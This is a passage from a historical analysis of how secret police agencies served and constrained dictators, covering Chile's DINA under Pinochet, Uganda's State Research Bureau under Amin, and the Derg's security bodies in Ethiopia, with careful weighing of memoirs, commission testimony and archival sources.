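The DINA could hardly report on Leigh in a bulletin that he received. Anything it learned about a junta member, or about officers close to him, had to reach Pinochet another way, such as through the morning meeting. Pinochet could also ask questions there, while readers of the bulletin had to work out what was missing before they could ask about it. The bulletin may even have helped Pinochet by making the other junta members feel informed, since an admiral who received a daily summary of raids and arrests had less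 reason to demand a meeting about them.

Leigh later said in an interview that the junta never considered the DINA's activities at its meetings. This is compatible with the bulletin, since the four men could each have read it without discussing it together. Leigh had an obvious interest in claiming he knew little, because the DINA killed hundreds of people while he sat on the junta. The transcripts that Barros used run from 1973 to 1990, so historians can at least test Leigh's claim about the meetings.

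The bulletins themselves, if they survive, would answer many more questions. Contreras said in 2005 that he had two hours to hand over the agency to his successor, General Odlanier Mena, and that if anyone burned the files, it must have been Mena. The judge presented him with a retired lieutenant colonel's statement that Contreras himself had ordered some of the files destroyed.

The other services had men inside the DINA, but Contreras seems to have prevented them from keeping their commanders fully informed. Remember-Chile describes an inner circle of thirty to forty people, the General Command, who were the only ones who knew the whole plan. Contreras kept out officers of any rank whose first loyalty was to their own service, and told everyone else only what their task required. A navy lieutenant on an arrest team could tell his admiral about that team's prisoners, but not what Contreras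 said at 7:30.

Contreras came closest to having a monopoly on information. Pinochet depended on him for what the DINA knew, and had few ways to find out what he left out. Pablo Policzer, the political scientist whose work is the source for the account of the daily briefings, treats this as a general problem of dictatorship. In *Si con el diablo hay que hablar, con el diablo se habla*, Policzer (2015) points out that police agents have strong reasons to hide their abuses from superiors who control their careers and even their lives, and that a dictatorship has few independent sources to check them against. In Chile, human rights organizations, which the regime saw as enemies, collected systematic records of police operations. Some people at the top of the regime compared these records with the internal reports, and this sometimes confirmed their suspicion that the reports were unreliable.

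### Men, money and informers

In February 1974 the attaché's informant put the DINA at about 700 members, growing towards 1,100. Historians usually put its full size at 3,800 officers, agents and administrative staff, with a budget of $27 million a year. These figures come from a January 1979 staff report for the US Senate, based on CIA briefings. The typed report gives 38,000 staff, which the National Security Archive treats as a slip. The budget supports that correction, since $27 million is about $7,100 for each of 3,800 people but only $710 for each of 38,000. In 2008 the Chilean army gave a judge a list of 1,097 agents, which is probably incomplete if the Senate figure is roughly right.

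The DINA's budget is less certain than the size of its staff because much of its money was off the books. Remember-Chile reports that the DINA raised some $40 million by draining a state fishing company and then borrowing from the central bank to cover the losses, which officials blamed on the previous government. It also ran businesses and seized vehicles from prisoners. Contreras seems to have asked Pinochet for more state money. Amorós reproduces a secret letter from September 1975 in which Contreras asks Pinochet for another $600,000 to post agents in embassies and to "neutralize" the junta's main opponents abroad. If the letter is genuine, Pinochet was funding foreign operations that the other three members of the junta may not have known about.

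Contreras claimed that the DINA had about 50,000 informers, while Remember-Chile gives 20,000 to 30,000, over half of them in government offices. The lower range is safer because Contreras may have exaggerated to maintain his reputation.

Even his own figure of 50,000 informers would not have made a plot among officers very risky by itself. Chile had about ten million people, so that would have been one informer for every 200. If informers had been equally common among officers, a plotter who sounded out five colleagues would have had about a 98% chance of avoiding them all. What mattered to a general was how many informers were in his own circle and how many he imagined there were. None of these totals reveals the first, but there is better evidence on the second. Remember-Chile reports that the mere suspicion that a colleague worked for the DINA was enough to stop political talk in government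 offices.

### Generals, ministers and rival services

The DINA's first victims within the regime were overruled rather than killed. In mid-1974 Contreras told the cabinet that leftist infiltrators had stolen documents from a minister's desk. General Óscar Bonilla, the interior minister, asked for evidence. Contreras refused, saying that "certain things can't be said in front of strangers". Bonilla turned to Pinochet, who sided with Contreras, a colonel, and used the theft to justify more DINA control inside the ministries.

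General Sergio Arellano had led a helicopter tour of provincial prisons a month after the coup, during which his men executed about seventy prisoners. In November 1974 even he wrote to Pinochet that Contreras, his junior in rank, would not answer his inquiries on behalf of prisoners' families. He compared the DINA to the Gestapo. Remember-Chile says that Pinochet reassured such critics individually and then passed their names to Contreras, who increased surveillance inside the military.

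This account draws partly on insiders whom Dinges and Landau could not name while Pinochet ruled, so it is hard to confirm that names were passed on. If they were, Pinochet had an easy way to find out who was discontented, because generals who saw him as their best protection against the DINA revealed their discontent to him.

Some officers learned of the danger when they had done no more than complain. The head of CECIFA, a naval officer named Raúl Monsalve, objected to the DINA's methods and thought that it should answer to the Ministry of Defense. His staff called the agency "the monster". After a meeting at the ministry in early 1974, General Nicanor Díaz, acting chief of the National Defense Staff, told him to moderate his objections or DINA personnel might fabricate an "incident" that would destroy his career. The warning, which reached the attaché through CECIFA's friends, shows what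 a senior general thought the DINA capable of three months after it began, but it does not prove that such a plan existed.

Besides the veto over appointments that the truth commission described, the DINA demanded and received a quota of senior posts in every ministry. Many ministers were generals, and they began to see the agency as a shadow government.

The DINA's longest fight was with the air force, whose intelligence service Leigh directed. That service was known for brutality, and in 1974 it was running its own campaign against the MIR, a revolutionary left-wing movement. According to Remember-Chile, DINA men picked up prisoners whom the air force had released, tortured them again and often made them disappear. Colonel Edgardo Ceballos, who led the air force campaign, began hiding his prisoners and arranged with human rights groups to get them into foreign embassies. Amorós writes that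 whenever the DINA quarreled with another service, Pinochet took Contreras's side.

DINA agents told people that they came from army or navy intelligence. Complaints about an arrest then went to the wrong service, whose officers spent days discovering that the DINA was responsible. According to the attaché, the services were furious about the wasted time and the effect on their reputations.

Leigh withdrew all air force officers from the DINA in 1976 because of his disagreements with Contreras. This was the strongest known response by any member of the junta, but it also meant that he lost whatever those officers could tell him from inside the agency.

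### Prats, Lutz and Bonilla

The DINA killed one general, Carlos Prats, who had commanded the army before Pinochet and served as a minister under Salvador Allende, the elected president whom the coup overthrew. By 1974 Prats was living in Buenos Aires and writing memoirs in which he argued that military intervention in politics would destroy the armed forces. Friends still serving in Chile sent him letters by hand. The DINA obtained some of the letters, and its agents reported to Contreras on the manuscript.

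A few weeks before Prats died, a man with a false Argentine accent telephoned to warn him of a plot and begged him to leave the country. Prats applied for a new passport at the Chilean consulate, where the application stalled. Shortly after midnight on 30 September 1974, he drove home with his wife, Sofía Cuthbert, and got out to open the garage. When he got back in, a bomb under the car exploded and killed them both. The National Security Archive and Remember-Chile identify the bomber as Michael Townley, a DINA agent who took part in the murder of Orlando Letelier in Washington two years later.

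Prats was in exile and commanded no troops, so his murder does not show that the DINA could kill a man who did. He mattered because disappointed officers could write to him. Contreras would also have learned who those officers were from the intercepted letters, which would have been useful whether or not Prats died.

The deaths of two serving generals are much harder to interpret. Lutz died in circumstances that Amorós calls confused, about two months after the meeting at which Pinochet spoke of himself as the DINA. Bonilla died in an air accident in early 1975, some months after his quarrel with Contreras. Amorós writes that there are well-founded suspicions that the DINA murdered both.

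The case for murder rests on motive, timing and precedent. Bonilla had challenged Contreras in front of the cabinet, and Lutz had seen generals question the agency's conduct. Both men died within half a year after Prats, whose killing had shown that the DINA would kill a general. But Amorós (2009) names no agent, order or method in either case, while the evidence in the Prats case includes all three. Aircraft crashes and sudden deaths can also have ordinary causes. Pinochet could move or retire an army general by signing a paper, which was much safer than killing him. Precedent makes murder possible here but not likely, and neither death can count as proof that the DINA killed serving members of the regime.

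Whatever the truth about each death, a general who had seen Prats, Lutz and Bonilla die within half a year could not know which of them had been murdered, and had good reason to assume the worst before writing a letter like Arellano's.

### Why Pinochet replaced the agency

Decrees of August 1977 abolished the DINA and created the CNI. Many DINA agents moved to the new agency, and the embassy found a loophole in the decree that would let the CNI detain people. The National Security Archive concludes that the CNI, like the DINA, reported only to Pinochet. Contreras oversimplified the change in 2005 when he said that the DINA had fulfilled its mission and that Pinochet wanted an agency that came under the Interior Ministry and could not arrest people.

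The DINA's immediate trouble came from abroad. On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Letelier, who had been a minister and ambassador under Allende, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. By August 1977 the FBI was concentrating on the DINA. But the CIA's daily report on the dissolution also described pressure within Chile, where Pinochet "had been under fire from civilian and military officials for months" to curb the agency. Rivas Nieto and Rey García (2009) likewise attribute the DINA's fall to struggles with rivals for control of the government.

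Policzer's explanation in *Organizing coercion in authoritarian Chile* (2001) is about management. He argues that the DINA solved many of the problems the regime had faced when each service did its own repression, but it did little to improve the rulers' knowledge of what their agents were doing, and it "began to run amok". Its replacement allowed closer internal monitoring while outside monitoring was also increasing. In his earlier essay on information, he describes a struggle within the regime between "exterminators", who wanted to destroy Marxists physically, and "architects", who wanted to change the country's institutions. The architects sometimes shared an interest with the regime's opponents in restraining the police.

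These explanations fit together, because a bombing in the American capital turned the DINA from an asset into a liability and strengthened those in the government who already disliked Contreras. Scholars disagree about how much changed afterward. Matei and de Castro García write that the CNI kept using the same violent methods, while reviewers of Policzer's *The Rise and Fall of Repression in Chile* summarize him as finding it markedly more restrained. The National Security Archive notes that disappearances diminished but that CNI agents continued to commit atrocities until 1990.

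Pinochet moved carefully against Contreras, who ran the new agency until 3 November 1977, when Pinochet promoted him to general and gave him an engineering command. Soon after the August decrees, the embassy had seen no good sign that Contreras would go. The CIA had briefly paid him as an informant in mid-1975. After the United States indicted him in 1978, Pinochet protected him from prosecution. The National Security Archive attributes this to blackmail, saying Contreras let it be known that he had hidden documents showing Pinochet had ordered the Letelier murder. A secret police that answers to one ruler can give him an advantage over his colleagues but also leave him exposed to its director, who knows what he ordered.

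The pressure from military officials also bears on how strong Pinochet was. In Svolik's model, a fully established dictator has no colleagues who can credibly threaten him. In 1977 Pinochet was president and had run a secret police for nearly four years, yet he still had to give way to complaints from his own officers, or at least thought it wise to look as if he had.

### Leigh's removal

On 24 July 1978, eleven months after the DINA's abolition, Pinochet forced Leigh out of the junta. Leigh had begun to openly criticize Pinochet's policies and permanent military government. WordDisk's *Government Junta of Chile (1973)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and therefore a weak source for details, reports that Pinochet declared Leigh unfit for office, that the removal almost led to a military insurrection, and that General Fernando Matthei of the air force took Leigh's seat.

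While all four founding members were still on the junta, Pinochet removed only one of them, and he did so after the DINA had been abolished. This does not fit well with the view that the DINA made him dominant. If fear of the agency had been what mainly restrained the other commanders, the months after its abolition should have been a bad time to expel one of them.

The CNI may have done the same work as the DINA, since it had the staff and presumably much of the knowledge, and it reported to Pinochet. But none of the accounts of Leigh's fall used here mentions surveillance, a file or a threat from the secret police. Alternatively, the DINA may have already weakened Leigh. It had taken over the repression, in which air force intelligence had been a rival, and by 1976 Leigh had no officers left inside it. That is plausible, but it explains his isolation from the secret police better than his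 isolation from Merino and Mendoza.

The attitude of Merino and Mendoza seems to explain Leigh's removal in 1978 better than secret information does. In 1974 Leigh had opposed giving one person both executive and legislative power, and he accepted Pinochet's presidency only after Merino and Mendoza warned him that the junta would otherwise split. When Leigh was removed, they kept their seats and went on governing with Pinochet. The air force alone could not match the army, and with the navy and the police unwilling to join it, resistance would have been close to hopeless. The coalition models predict this outcome without secret information when everyone knows how many troops the others have and the strongest member has enough support to expel one of the others.

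Those models raise the question of why Merino would help remove a colleague when he might be next. Barros's argument about the junta's rules suggests an answer, although he does not make this point about 1978 himself. The commander of each service held a veto, so Matthei inherited Leigh's when he replaced him. Merino was agreeing to replace Leigh while the air force kept its vote.

Barros goes further and denies that the regime was personalist at all. He finds that the navy and air force commanders defended the junta's collective character against Pinochet's attempts to combine executive and legislative power, and that the 1980 constitution was a compromise that ended the dispute. It later kept the regime from deciding the outcome of the 1988 plebiscite on its own. His evidence is unusually good because the transcripts record what the members said in private. They cannot show what a member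 left unsaid for fear of the DINA, and a unanimous vote may reflect agreement or intimidation. But fear does not easily explain why the commanders sometimes refused Pinochet what he wanted.

The evidence for the DINA's power over other officers is strongest for those below the junta. Generals whom Pinochet could dismiss lost disputes with the agency's director, Colonel Manuel Contreras, were put under surveillance and came to believe that the DINA could ruin or kill them. The other junta members, Merino, Leigh and Mendoza, each commanded a separate service, and there is no evidence that the DINA arrested or physically attacked any of them. It weakened them mostly by keeping them from knowing what their government was doing and from having a say in it.

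## Uganda: memoirs and inquiries on Amin's State Research Bureau

Idi Amin had fewer equals than Pinochet because his Defence Council of commanders was only advisory. But the commanders had troops, and there were several mutinies during his eight years in power, so a secret police that answered to him had good reason to concentrate on officers. The State Research Bureau watched and harassed some of the most senior men in the regime, but there is less evidence of this than of what its agents did to civilians.

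Much of the early evidence comes from people who had fled. The best-known memoir is *A State of Blood* by Henry Kyemba. According to the Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor, he had been private secretary to Milton Obote, the president Amin overthrew. Kyemba then served in Amin's cabinet. Peterson and Taylor (2013), in *Rethinking the state in Idi Amin's Uganda*, point out that he had recently defected and was seeking asylum in Britain when he published. They add that exiles supplied much of what foreign journalists and scholars wrote about Amin.

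In 1986 a later government set up a human rights commission under Justice Arthur Oder, and it also heard from the men who had run Amin's agencies. Peterson, in *Archive materials*, counts 608 oral witnesses and eighteen volumes of testimony. Lowman (2020), in *Beyond Idi Amin*, combines those volumes with an inquiry from Amin's own time, Ugandan archives and 76 interviews. Several of the former security men testified while in custody, so they had strong reasons to blame others.

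### A new agency in the old offices

*Intelligence Sector Reform in Uganda* (Agaba, 2009) describes Obote's secret police, the General Service Unit, as a paramilitary group designed to counter threats from within the police and the army and staffed largely by northerners linked to Obote. After his coup, Amin disbanded the unit, and a decree of March 1971 let his men detain its former staff without trial.

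Replacing the old unit took longer. Lowman dates the new organization to September 1971, when Major Leone Ozi began recruiting about 90 educated army officers, whom Israeli, American and British advisers helped to train. It drew on the old unit's budget, moved into its offices at Nakasero in central Kampala, and had no name until March 1972. Ugandan witnesses usually call it the State Research Centre. It eventually had up to 2,000 staff, some of whom earned six times an ordinary soldier's pay.

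Those salaries made a post in the Bureau a valuable gift, so army commanders sent Amin's recruiters their favorites. Amin also merged his presidential escort into the agency. Most of the escort were Nubian-speaking soldiers who had been with him since before the coup. Ozi tried to train and discipline the newcomers, quarreled with them, and fled to Sudan in 1973.

His successor, Francis Itabuka, told the Oder commission that the real power lay with his deputy, Farouk Minawa, who had Amin's ear. A July 1976 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, had already described Itabuka as the nominal commander and "Major Farouk" as the real one. Former agents told Lowman the same, so the claim does not rest only on the word of a former director with reason to play down his role. The reporting line to Amin therefore bypassed the agency's director. Itabuka remained director until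 1977, and Minawa then took over openly.

The Bureau shared its work with two other agencies.

| Agency | Created | In charge | Base in Kampala | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Police | 1967, under Obote | Hussein Marella, then Albert Drajua from 1974 | Makindye | Arresting soldiers |
| State Research Bureau | September 1971 | Leone Ozi, Francis Itabuka, Farouk Minawa | Nakasero | Intelligence, presidential security |
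| Public Safety Unit | November 1971 | Ali Towilli and Kassim Obura | Naguru | Armed robbery, strikes, later trading offenses |

Lowman describes the Public Safety Unit as an armed police force that also tortured and killed political prisoners. This fits the evidence better than Agaba's chapter, which describes it as a political intelligence unit, because Ugandans were still reporting robberies to the unit in 1978.

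The three agencies sometimes targeted one another's members. On 3 October 1973 four military policemen arrested a Bureau sergeant, Eriseyo Mangwi, at his home. Itabuka asked Marella to release Mangwi, but Marella refused. When Drajua took over the Military Police the next year, he found no trace of Mangwi, who had presumably died in custody. Lowman records no attempt by Amin to help the Bureau in this case, whereas Pinochet backed the DINA in its disputes with other services. Amin may have preferred agencies that could not unite against him. Greitens would expect this preference in a ruler who feared his own officers more than the public.

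### Watching ministers and commanders

The clearest testimony about surveillance at the top of the regime comes from Mustafa Adrisi, whom Amin made vice president in January 1977. Adrisi was popular in the army. He told the Oder commission that Amin's intelligence men kept reporting his popularity, and that Amin summoned him four times to ask why he wanted to overthrow the government. Adrisi offered to retire. Another man warned Amin that the government would fall if he removed Adrisi, and Amin left Adrisi alone.

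In this case the reports made Amin suspicious of Adrisi but gave him no way to act, because Adrisi had soldiers behind him. The suspicion had some basis, since Adrisi later said that he had been considering action against Amin by April 1978, when the car accident that set off the mutinies took him out of the contest. But the reports Adrisi described were about his popularity, which was obvious in the barracks, and they do not seem to have included evidence of a plot.

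A minister without Adrisi's following had less protection. Peter Madrama, whom Minawa had recruited, ransacked the home of the finance minister, Moses Ali, on Minawa's orders. Itabuka dismissed Madrama for acting without clearance, but Minawa reinstated him at once. Since Itabuka left the Bureau in 1977, the raid must have come before 1978, when Ali and Amin argued in the Defence Council over money missing from a fund for a Muslim headquarters. Amin then dismissed Ali from the ministry and the army, and gunmen later attacked him at his home. The Bureau harassed Ali well before his fall, but Lowman's sources do not show what the searchers wanted or whether Amin knew about the raid.

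Another minister, Michael Ondoga, was killed in early 1974 after serving as Amin's foreign minister. Itabuka classed the murder as an "outside case", his term for agents settling private scores. Itabuka had an interest in keeping it off the Bureau's official record. If he was right, though, this was a severe agency problem, because men hired to protect Amin had killed a prominent politician without orders, and Amin had to face the anger of Ondoga's fellow Lugbara in the army.

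### The Arube affair

Some of those Lugbara soldiers joined the revolt of 23–24 March 1974. In *Senior officers Arube, Aseni attempt to overthrow Amin*, Mugabe calls it the first military attempt to remove Amin from power. Its leaders, Brigadier Charles Arube and Lieutenant Colonel Elly Aseni, came from Amin's own people, the Kakwa of the northwest.

Amin sent Arube, the acting chief of staff, on a course in the Soviet Union, and Marella of the Military Police took his place while he was away. Aseni, a former commander of the Malire regiment, an armored unit in Kampala, had a more personal quarrel with Marella. Isaac Bakka, a retired captain who knew both plotters, told Mugabe that Marella had murdered Aseni's wife and children. He also said he had seen Aseni and Marella hold pistols to each other's stomachs at the regiment's gate until another officer disarmed them and took them to Amin,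 who made them reconcile. If so, Amin could have known that Aseni was dangerous without the secret police.

Arube and Aseni confided in trusted officers, who passed the plan down to their juniors. They promised to "sort out" the foreigners in the armed forces, above all Marella, who was from southern Sudan, and Towilli of the Public Safety Unit, whom Mugabe describes as Congolese. After a last briefing at about eight in the evening, Arube gave his men three hours, because he believed that the wanted men in the army, police and Bureau would then hear of the operation and escape.

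Soldiers attacked the Military Police at Makindye and the Public Safety Unit at Naguru, but found neither Marella nor Towilli. At about one in the morning, Arube telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Abdul Kisule, who commanded an artillery regiment at Masindi, north of the capital, and ordered him to arrest Marella. Kisule telephoned Amin to ask whether the order was his. Amin said no, and Kisule prepared his regiment for an attack, but none came.

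Arube died that night or soon after. Lowman writes that he was shot in the fighting, while Mugabe writes that he was captured and then killed. A Kampala radio broadcast on 24 March reported an officer's suicide, presumably Arube's.

Neither Lowman nor Mugabe mentions any warning from the Bureau. If only twenty men knew of the plan and each had a 25% chance of reporting it, the chance of it staying secret would have been about 0.3%. If each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the plan would have had a 36% chance of staying secret. So the Bureau probably had few informers among these officers, or their shared anger kept most of them quiet. The rebels' main targets ran two of Amin's security agencies, which supports the objection that such agencies can provoke the revolts they are meant to prevent.

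Amin survived by confronting the rebellious soldiers in person, in some accounts still in his pajamas, and promising them concessions and promotions. Marella went home to Sudan with a convoy of spoils, and Adrisi became chief of staff. Some of the promotions were appointments to the Bureau. One former agent told Lowman that he had sided with Aseni in March and was fast-tracked into it afterward. Amin was using the agency to placate officers whom it might otherwise have had to watch.

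### The Bureau officer among the witnesses

In April 1974 Amin asked Kisule to chair an inquiry into the revolt. Kisule told Mugabe in an interview many years later that Amin toured the country and picked the witnesses himself. One was an operations officer from the Bureau, who reported what every officer said directly to Amin.

The witnesses spoke more frankly than this arrangement would suggest. By Kisule's account, all the senior officers spoke about disappearances and blamed the presidential bodyguards, the Bureau, the Military Police and the Public Safety Unit. They named Marella, Towilli and Obura, and held Amin responsible for the trouble. Officers from the northwest also resented his absence from Ondoga's burial. But nobody discussed the planning of the coup, partly, Kisule thought, because most of the witnesses were Arube's friends.

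He does not say whether they knew what the Bureau's man was doing. If they did, they were willing to let Amin hear a complaint that much of the army shared. That was fairly safe, because he could hardly punish all his senior officers a month after a revolt, but saying who had known about the plot would have exposed particular men. If they did not know, their silence suggests that they were also wary of the inquiry. Either way, Amin heard what his officers thought of the security agencies, which he already knew from the attack on Makindye, but he did not get the names he would have needed for a purge.

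The informer could still tell Amin which officer had said what, a detail that a written report might leave out. Amin could have used this to decide whom to promote, post abroad or keep away from troops. There is no evidence that he punished any witness for testifying.

Kisule himself was frightened, although he had stayed loyal on the night of the revolt. He read the report aloud seated beside Amin, while Isaac Maliyamungu, an officer reputed to be the regime's executioner, stood behind him to make sure he left nothing out. Kisule said he almost failed to speak and felt as if he would choke.

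Mugabe obtained a faded page of the Defence Council's proceedings for 16 May 1974, which confirms that the Council heard the report and that the inquiry recommended trials. Kisule's memory is the only source for the claim about the informer, but the claim is plausible, partly because something similar happened in a second inquiry a few months later.

The trial of Aseni opened on 4 June. Mugabe writes that soldiers had decided to attempt another coup if the tribunal sentenced him to death, and that Amin learned this from military intelligence and secretly ordered an acquittal. Lowman writes instead that the soldiers demanded Aseni's release and Amin gave in. Mugabe's article names two different chairmen of the tribunal, while Lowman cites a radio report from the time, so Lowman's version seems more reliable. Amin later sent Aseni to Moscow as ambassador.

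### Who killed whom

The second inquiry concerned people who had disappeared since the 1971 coup. CSVR, a South African research center, says it ran from July 1974 to June 1975. Amin appointed a judge, Mohamed Saied, to lead it, along with two policemen and Captain Haruna Salim of the Bureau. Lowman cites the historian Alicia Decker's view that the commission was political theater, but he argues it was also a real opportunity for change. Hundreds of witnesses came forward, many of them women, and some confronted soldiers.

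The commission heard accounts of 308 disappearances. Lowman's tabulation attributes 157 of these to the army or its personnel, 39 to the Military Police, 15 to the Public Safety Unit and none to the Bureau. In another 77, nobody could identify who was responsible. Lowman suspects that the Bureau is absent because of pressure on the commissioners and the presence among them of Salim, a Bureau captain. USIP's *Truth Commission*, a summary by an American institute, reports instead that the commission blamed mainly the Public Safety Unit and the Bureau. Lowman's figures are the better guide to the commission's case count because they come from its own report, but Salim's place on the panel makes the count of zero poor evidence that the Bureau was innocent.

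By Lowman's monthly count, 104 of the 308 people disappeared before September 1971, when Ozi began recruiting for the Bureau. A small group of low-ranking army officers and military policemen, led by Marella, directed the killing of Acholi and Langi soldiers in 1971, which secured Amin's control of the army. Amin therefore carried out the largest purge of his rivals without the Bureau.

Agaba's chapter nonetheless attributes an estimated 300,000 killings to the Bureau. That equals the top of the International Commission of Jurists' range for everyone killed under Amin, which the Daily Monitor's *How many people did Amin really kill?* gives as 80,000 to 300,000. Exile groups and Amnesty International put the total at 500,000. The Daily Monitor article also repeats a claim that two thirds of an army of 9,000 appeared to have died in Amin's first year. That would be 6,000 men, more than the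 entire army of 5,700 he commanded at the coup. Nobody has a reliable total or can confidently divide any estimate among the agencies.

Most of the detailed stories about the Bureau concern civilians. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the 1971 Uganda Coup* quotes Wycliffe Kato, a former director of civil aviation whom Bureau agents held at Nakasero. He wrote that the Bureau sent out teams to kill people based on reports it had not investigated. Such reports were often malicious. James Bwogi, the director of Uganda's television and radio, died in custody in 1972 after colleagues who wanted his job wrote letters against him. When a cabinet member appealed on his behalf, Amin reportedly replied that numerous letters had incriminated Bwogi and nothing could be done. It is unclear which agency held Bwogi, but an intelligence service that relied on letters like these would have misled Amin about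 his colleagues too.

The Bureau's agents were also easy to recognize. Rezonville's *Uganda — Police, etc., 1971-1979*, a page about uniforms, quotes the writer George Ivan Smith on their expensive cars, which civilians could identify, and cites Kyemba's description of their gaudy clothes and "UVS" number plates. Being so visible helped them frighten civilians but made it hard to follow a general unnoticed. Itabuka estimated that the Bureau logged only about 10% of its arrests, so it would have struggled to build the files a ruler needs to check his colleagues' stories against each other. One former agent spent his time checking the accounts of state-owned textile and tea companies, while others sold forged passports.

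Most witnesses describe an agency that spent far more effort on terrorizing and robbing civilians than on spying on the ruling group. The evidence does not rule out a small, secret section that watched senior officers well and left no trace, and Minawa's private line to Amin would have suited such a section.

### Plots after 1974

Attempts against Amin continued. In June 1976 someone threw a grenade into his car at a police parade, killing his driver. Early the next year security men broke up a plot by exiles and officials. They discovered it because one plotter, Abudalla Anyuru, a former head of the Public Service Commission, made the mistake of trying to recruit an acquaintance, Kassim Obura of the Public Safety Unit, who had him and the others arrested. Both men were Langi. Obura worked for a regime that had massacred Langi soldiers, and Lowman writes that he knew any weakness would look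 like dissent. Obura therefore had good reason to report the approach, whatever he thought of Amin.

Apollo Lawoko, one of the Bureau's prisoners, wrote that interrogators at Nakasero later tortured him and his colleagues into implicating Archbishop Janani Luwum and Charles Oboth-Ofumbi, a minister who had served Amin since 1971. Both were shot dead in February 1977, along with another long-serving minister, Erinayo Oryema. The regime blamed their deaths on a car crash. Lawoko had good reason to hate the Bureau, but he admitted that there had been a real plot, which makes his denial of Oboth-Ofumbi's part in it more credible. The Bureau may have falsely presented a member of Amin's own cabinet to him as an enemy.

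That year the Bureau led a purge for the first time, rounding up Acholi and Langi men from the army and civil service. The Military Police and Public Safety Unit had come under closer control after the 1974 inquiries, and Amin relied increasingly on Minawa. Some commanders obstructed the arrests. Lieutenant Colonel Lambert of the 2nd regiment sent his Acholi and Langi soldiers on leave so they could escape. The Chui battalion at Gulu refused to let the Bureau's convoys into its barracks, and in 1978 its soldiers exchanged fire with Bureau men on the Gulu road.

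By then senior officers had reportedly asked Amin to give up the presidency, and several units had mutinied after Adrisi's accident. The fighting that followed drew Uganda into war with Tanzania, whose army forced Amin out in April 1979. Lowman argues that without that war Amin might have ruled for years more. In that case he would probably have kept power as he had in 1974, by promoting some officers, sending others away and giving in to the rest when they had enough troops.

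## Ethiopia: a defector's account, trial records and the killings inside the Derg

Mengistu Haile Mariam's colleagues in the Derg were in a weaker position than the regimental commanders with whom Amin kept having to bargain, because they had come to Addis Ababa as delegates. In June 1974 a group of radical officers led by Major Atnafu Abate asked military and police units to send three representatives each, and excluded senior officers, whom they associated with the emperor. Tiruneh's doctoral thesis, *The Ethiopian Revolution* (1990), which is based largely on Amharic newspapers and laws, puts the membership at 106. The more common figure of 120 apparently includes the committee's clerks.

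Delegates were protected by the units that had elected them, but the Derg soon broke that tie. In November 1974 an opposition newspaper reported that the army's Third Division had recalled its delegates, including Mengistu, but he stayed. The Derg jailed the members of some rebellious units, posted others to remote areas, and moved many unit committee members into government offices. After that, Tiruneh argues, Derg members were accountable only to the Derg.

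*Letter from Roger Barltrop of British Embassy in Addis Ababa, 'The Derg'* (Barltrop, 1977) relayed to London the West German debriefing of Captain Meles Maru, a Derg member who had defected. According to the debriefing, no unit had ever replaced its men in the Derg, although Western governments had assumed that units took turns sending members.

Ordinary members also knew less than the leading officers. In February 1975 the assembly clapped to approve the takeover of industry, but the leaders would not let anyone read out the list of companies because they expected members to leak it.

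### Who ran the security bodies

The Derg had two security bodies of its own, a Security Command that made arrests and an Intelligence Subcommittee that gathered information. As far as their duties can be told apart, neither did both parts of a secret police's work. Most of the details below come from Tiruneh's lists of office-holders.

| Body | In charge | Mengistu's control |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial bodyguard (the army's First Division) | Its own officers | None; the Derg posted it to remote areas in late 1974 |
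| Security Command | Lt. Col. Daniel Asfaw until February 1977; Major Getachew Shibeshi from April 1977 | Through Daniel by July 1976 at the latest, though Daniel's deputy favored Mengistu's rivals |
| Intelligence Subcommittee | Lt. Col. Teka Tulu until December 1976; Teka and Major Kasahun Tafese from February 1977 | Interrupted when his rivals sent Teka abroad in December 1976; secure from February 1977 |

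The Derg had its headquarters in the old palace of Emperor Menelik and also interrogated prisoners there. Plainclothes men took Original Wolde Giorgis to the palace in 1977, when she was 24. She told the interviewer Alex Last in *Ethiopia's Red Terror* that a commander ordered his men to "tear her apart". The police had a separate interrogation center in the city, Ma'ekelawi, where thousands of dissenters were tortured under the Derg, according to the journalists Yibeltal and Waldyes.

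### Aman Andom, November 1974

General Aman Andom was a popular war hero, and the Derg had made him its chairman because of his reputation. According to Country Studies, he thought the Derg was too large to govern, wanted reconciliation with the rebels in the northern province of Eritrea, and opposed executing the imprisoned officials of the old government. He resigned around 15 November 1974. Mengistu, the first vice-chairman, could learn Aman's views without an informer.

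Secret information may still have helped Mengistu persuade the others. Zantana's *Gen. Aman Andom was Killed by the Military Derg* describes a tape of a telephone call that Mengistu allegedly played to the members. On it, Aman refused to keep working with junior officers unless they accepted his changes, and spoke of the lowest-ranking ones with crude contempt. The page is unsigned and cites no sources, so the tape may be a legend. If it was real, somebody had recorded the head of state within ten weeks of the emperor's fall, perhaps using the old regime's spying network, which opposition papers were still urging the Derg to dismantle. Mengistu would have learned little from the tape, but it would have offended the men whose votes he needed.

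Aman bypassed the Derg and appealed directly to the army, but failed to win its support. The Derg had already subdued the units most likely to help him. On 7 October it had attacked the army engineers, killing five and imprisoning some three hundred, and surrounded the army's aviation unit. The bodyguard had handed over its own activists to save itself.

According to Zantana, Mengistu told the assembly on 23 November that Aman had refused to surrender and that soldiers had surrounded his house. Daniel later came in and reported that a tank had demolished the house and that Aman had killed himself. Tiruneh writes instead that Aman died in an exchange of fire with the Derg's security men, and that observers disagree about whether the Derg or Mengistu alone had ordered the arrest. The same day, the members voted on a list of more than 250 prisoners, and soldiers shot about sixty people, including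 two Derg members who had supported Aman. Zantana reports a belief that most members opposed the executions but were too frightened to speak. On this evidence, the soldiers around Aman's house decided the outcome, and the tape at most made it easier to justify.

### Sisay Habte and the limits of Daniel's soldiers

Brigadier General Teferi Banti, another outsider, succeeded Aman as chairman but had little power. By 1976 the Derg's leading officers disagreed about how to treat two Marxist parties. Mengistu had allied with the All-Ethiopia Socialist Movement. The larger Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party (EPRP) opposed military rule and began a campaign of assassinations that September. Major Sisay Habte, who ran the Derg's political and foreign affairs, wanted to conciliate the EPRP and was negotiating secretly with Eritrean rebels, while Mengistu wanted to fight both.

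In July 1976 Daniel arrested nineteen people, including Sisay, and they were executed on the 13th. Tiruneh concludes that Mengistu and his close associates killed them after discovering a possible plot to overthrow the government.

If so, secret information could have mattered more here than in any other purge. But the case the members heard afterward was weak. Sisay had supposedly changed his flights on trips abroad to meet agents of imperialism, and he had declined to lead a delegation to Moscow. Officials later compared him to Pinochet. Mengistu's colleagues were furious, so he had every reason to show them any solid evidence of a planned coup that Daniel's men had found.

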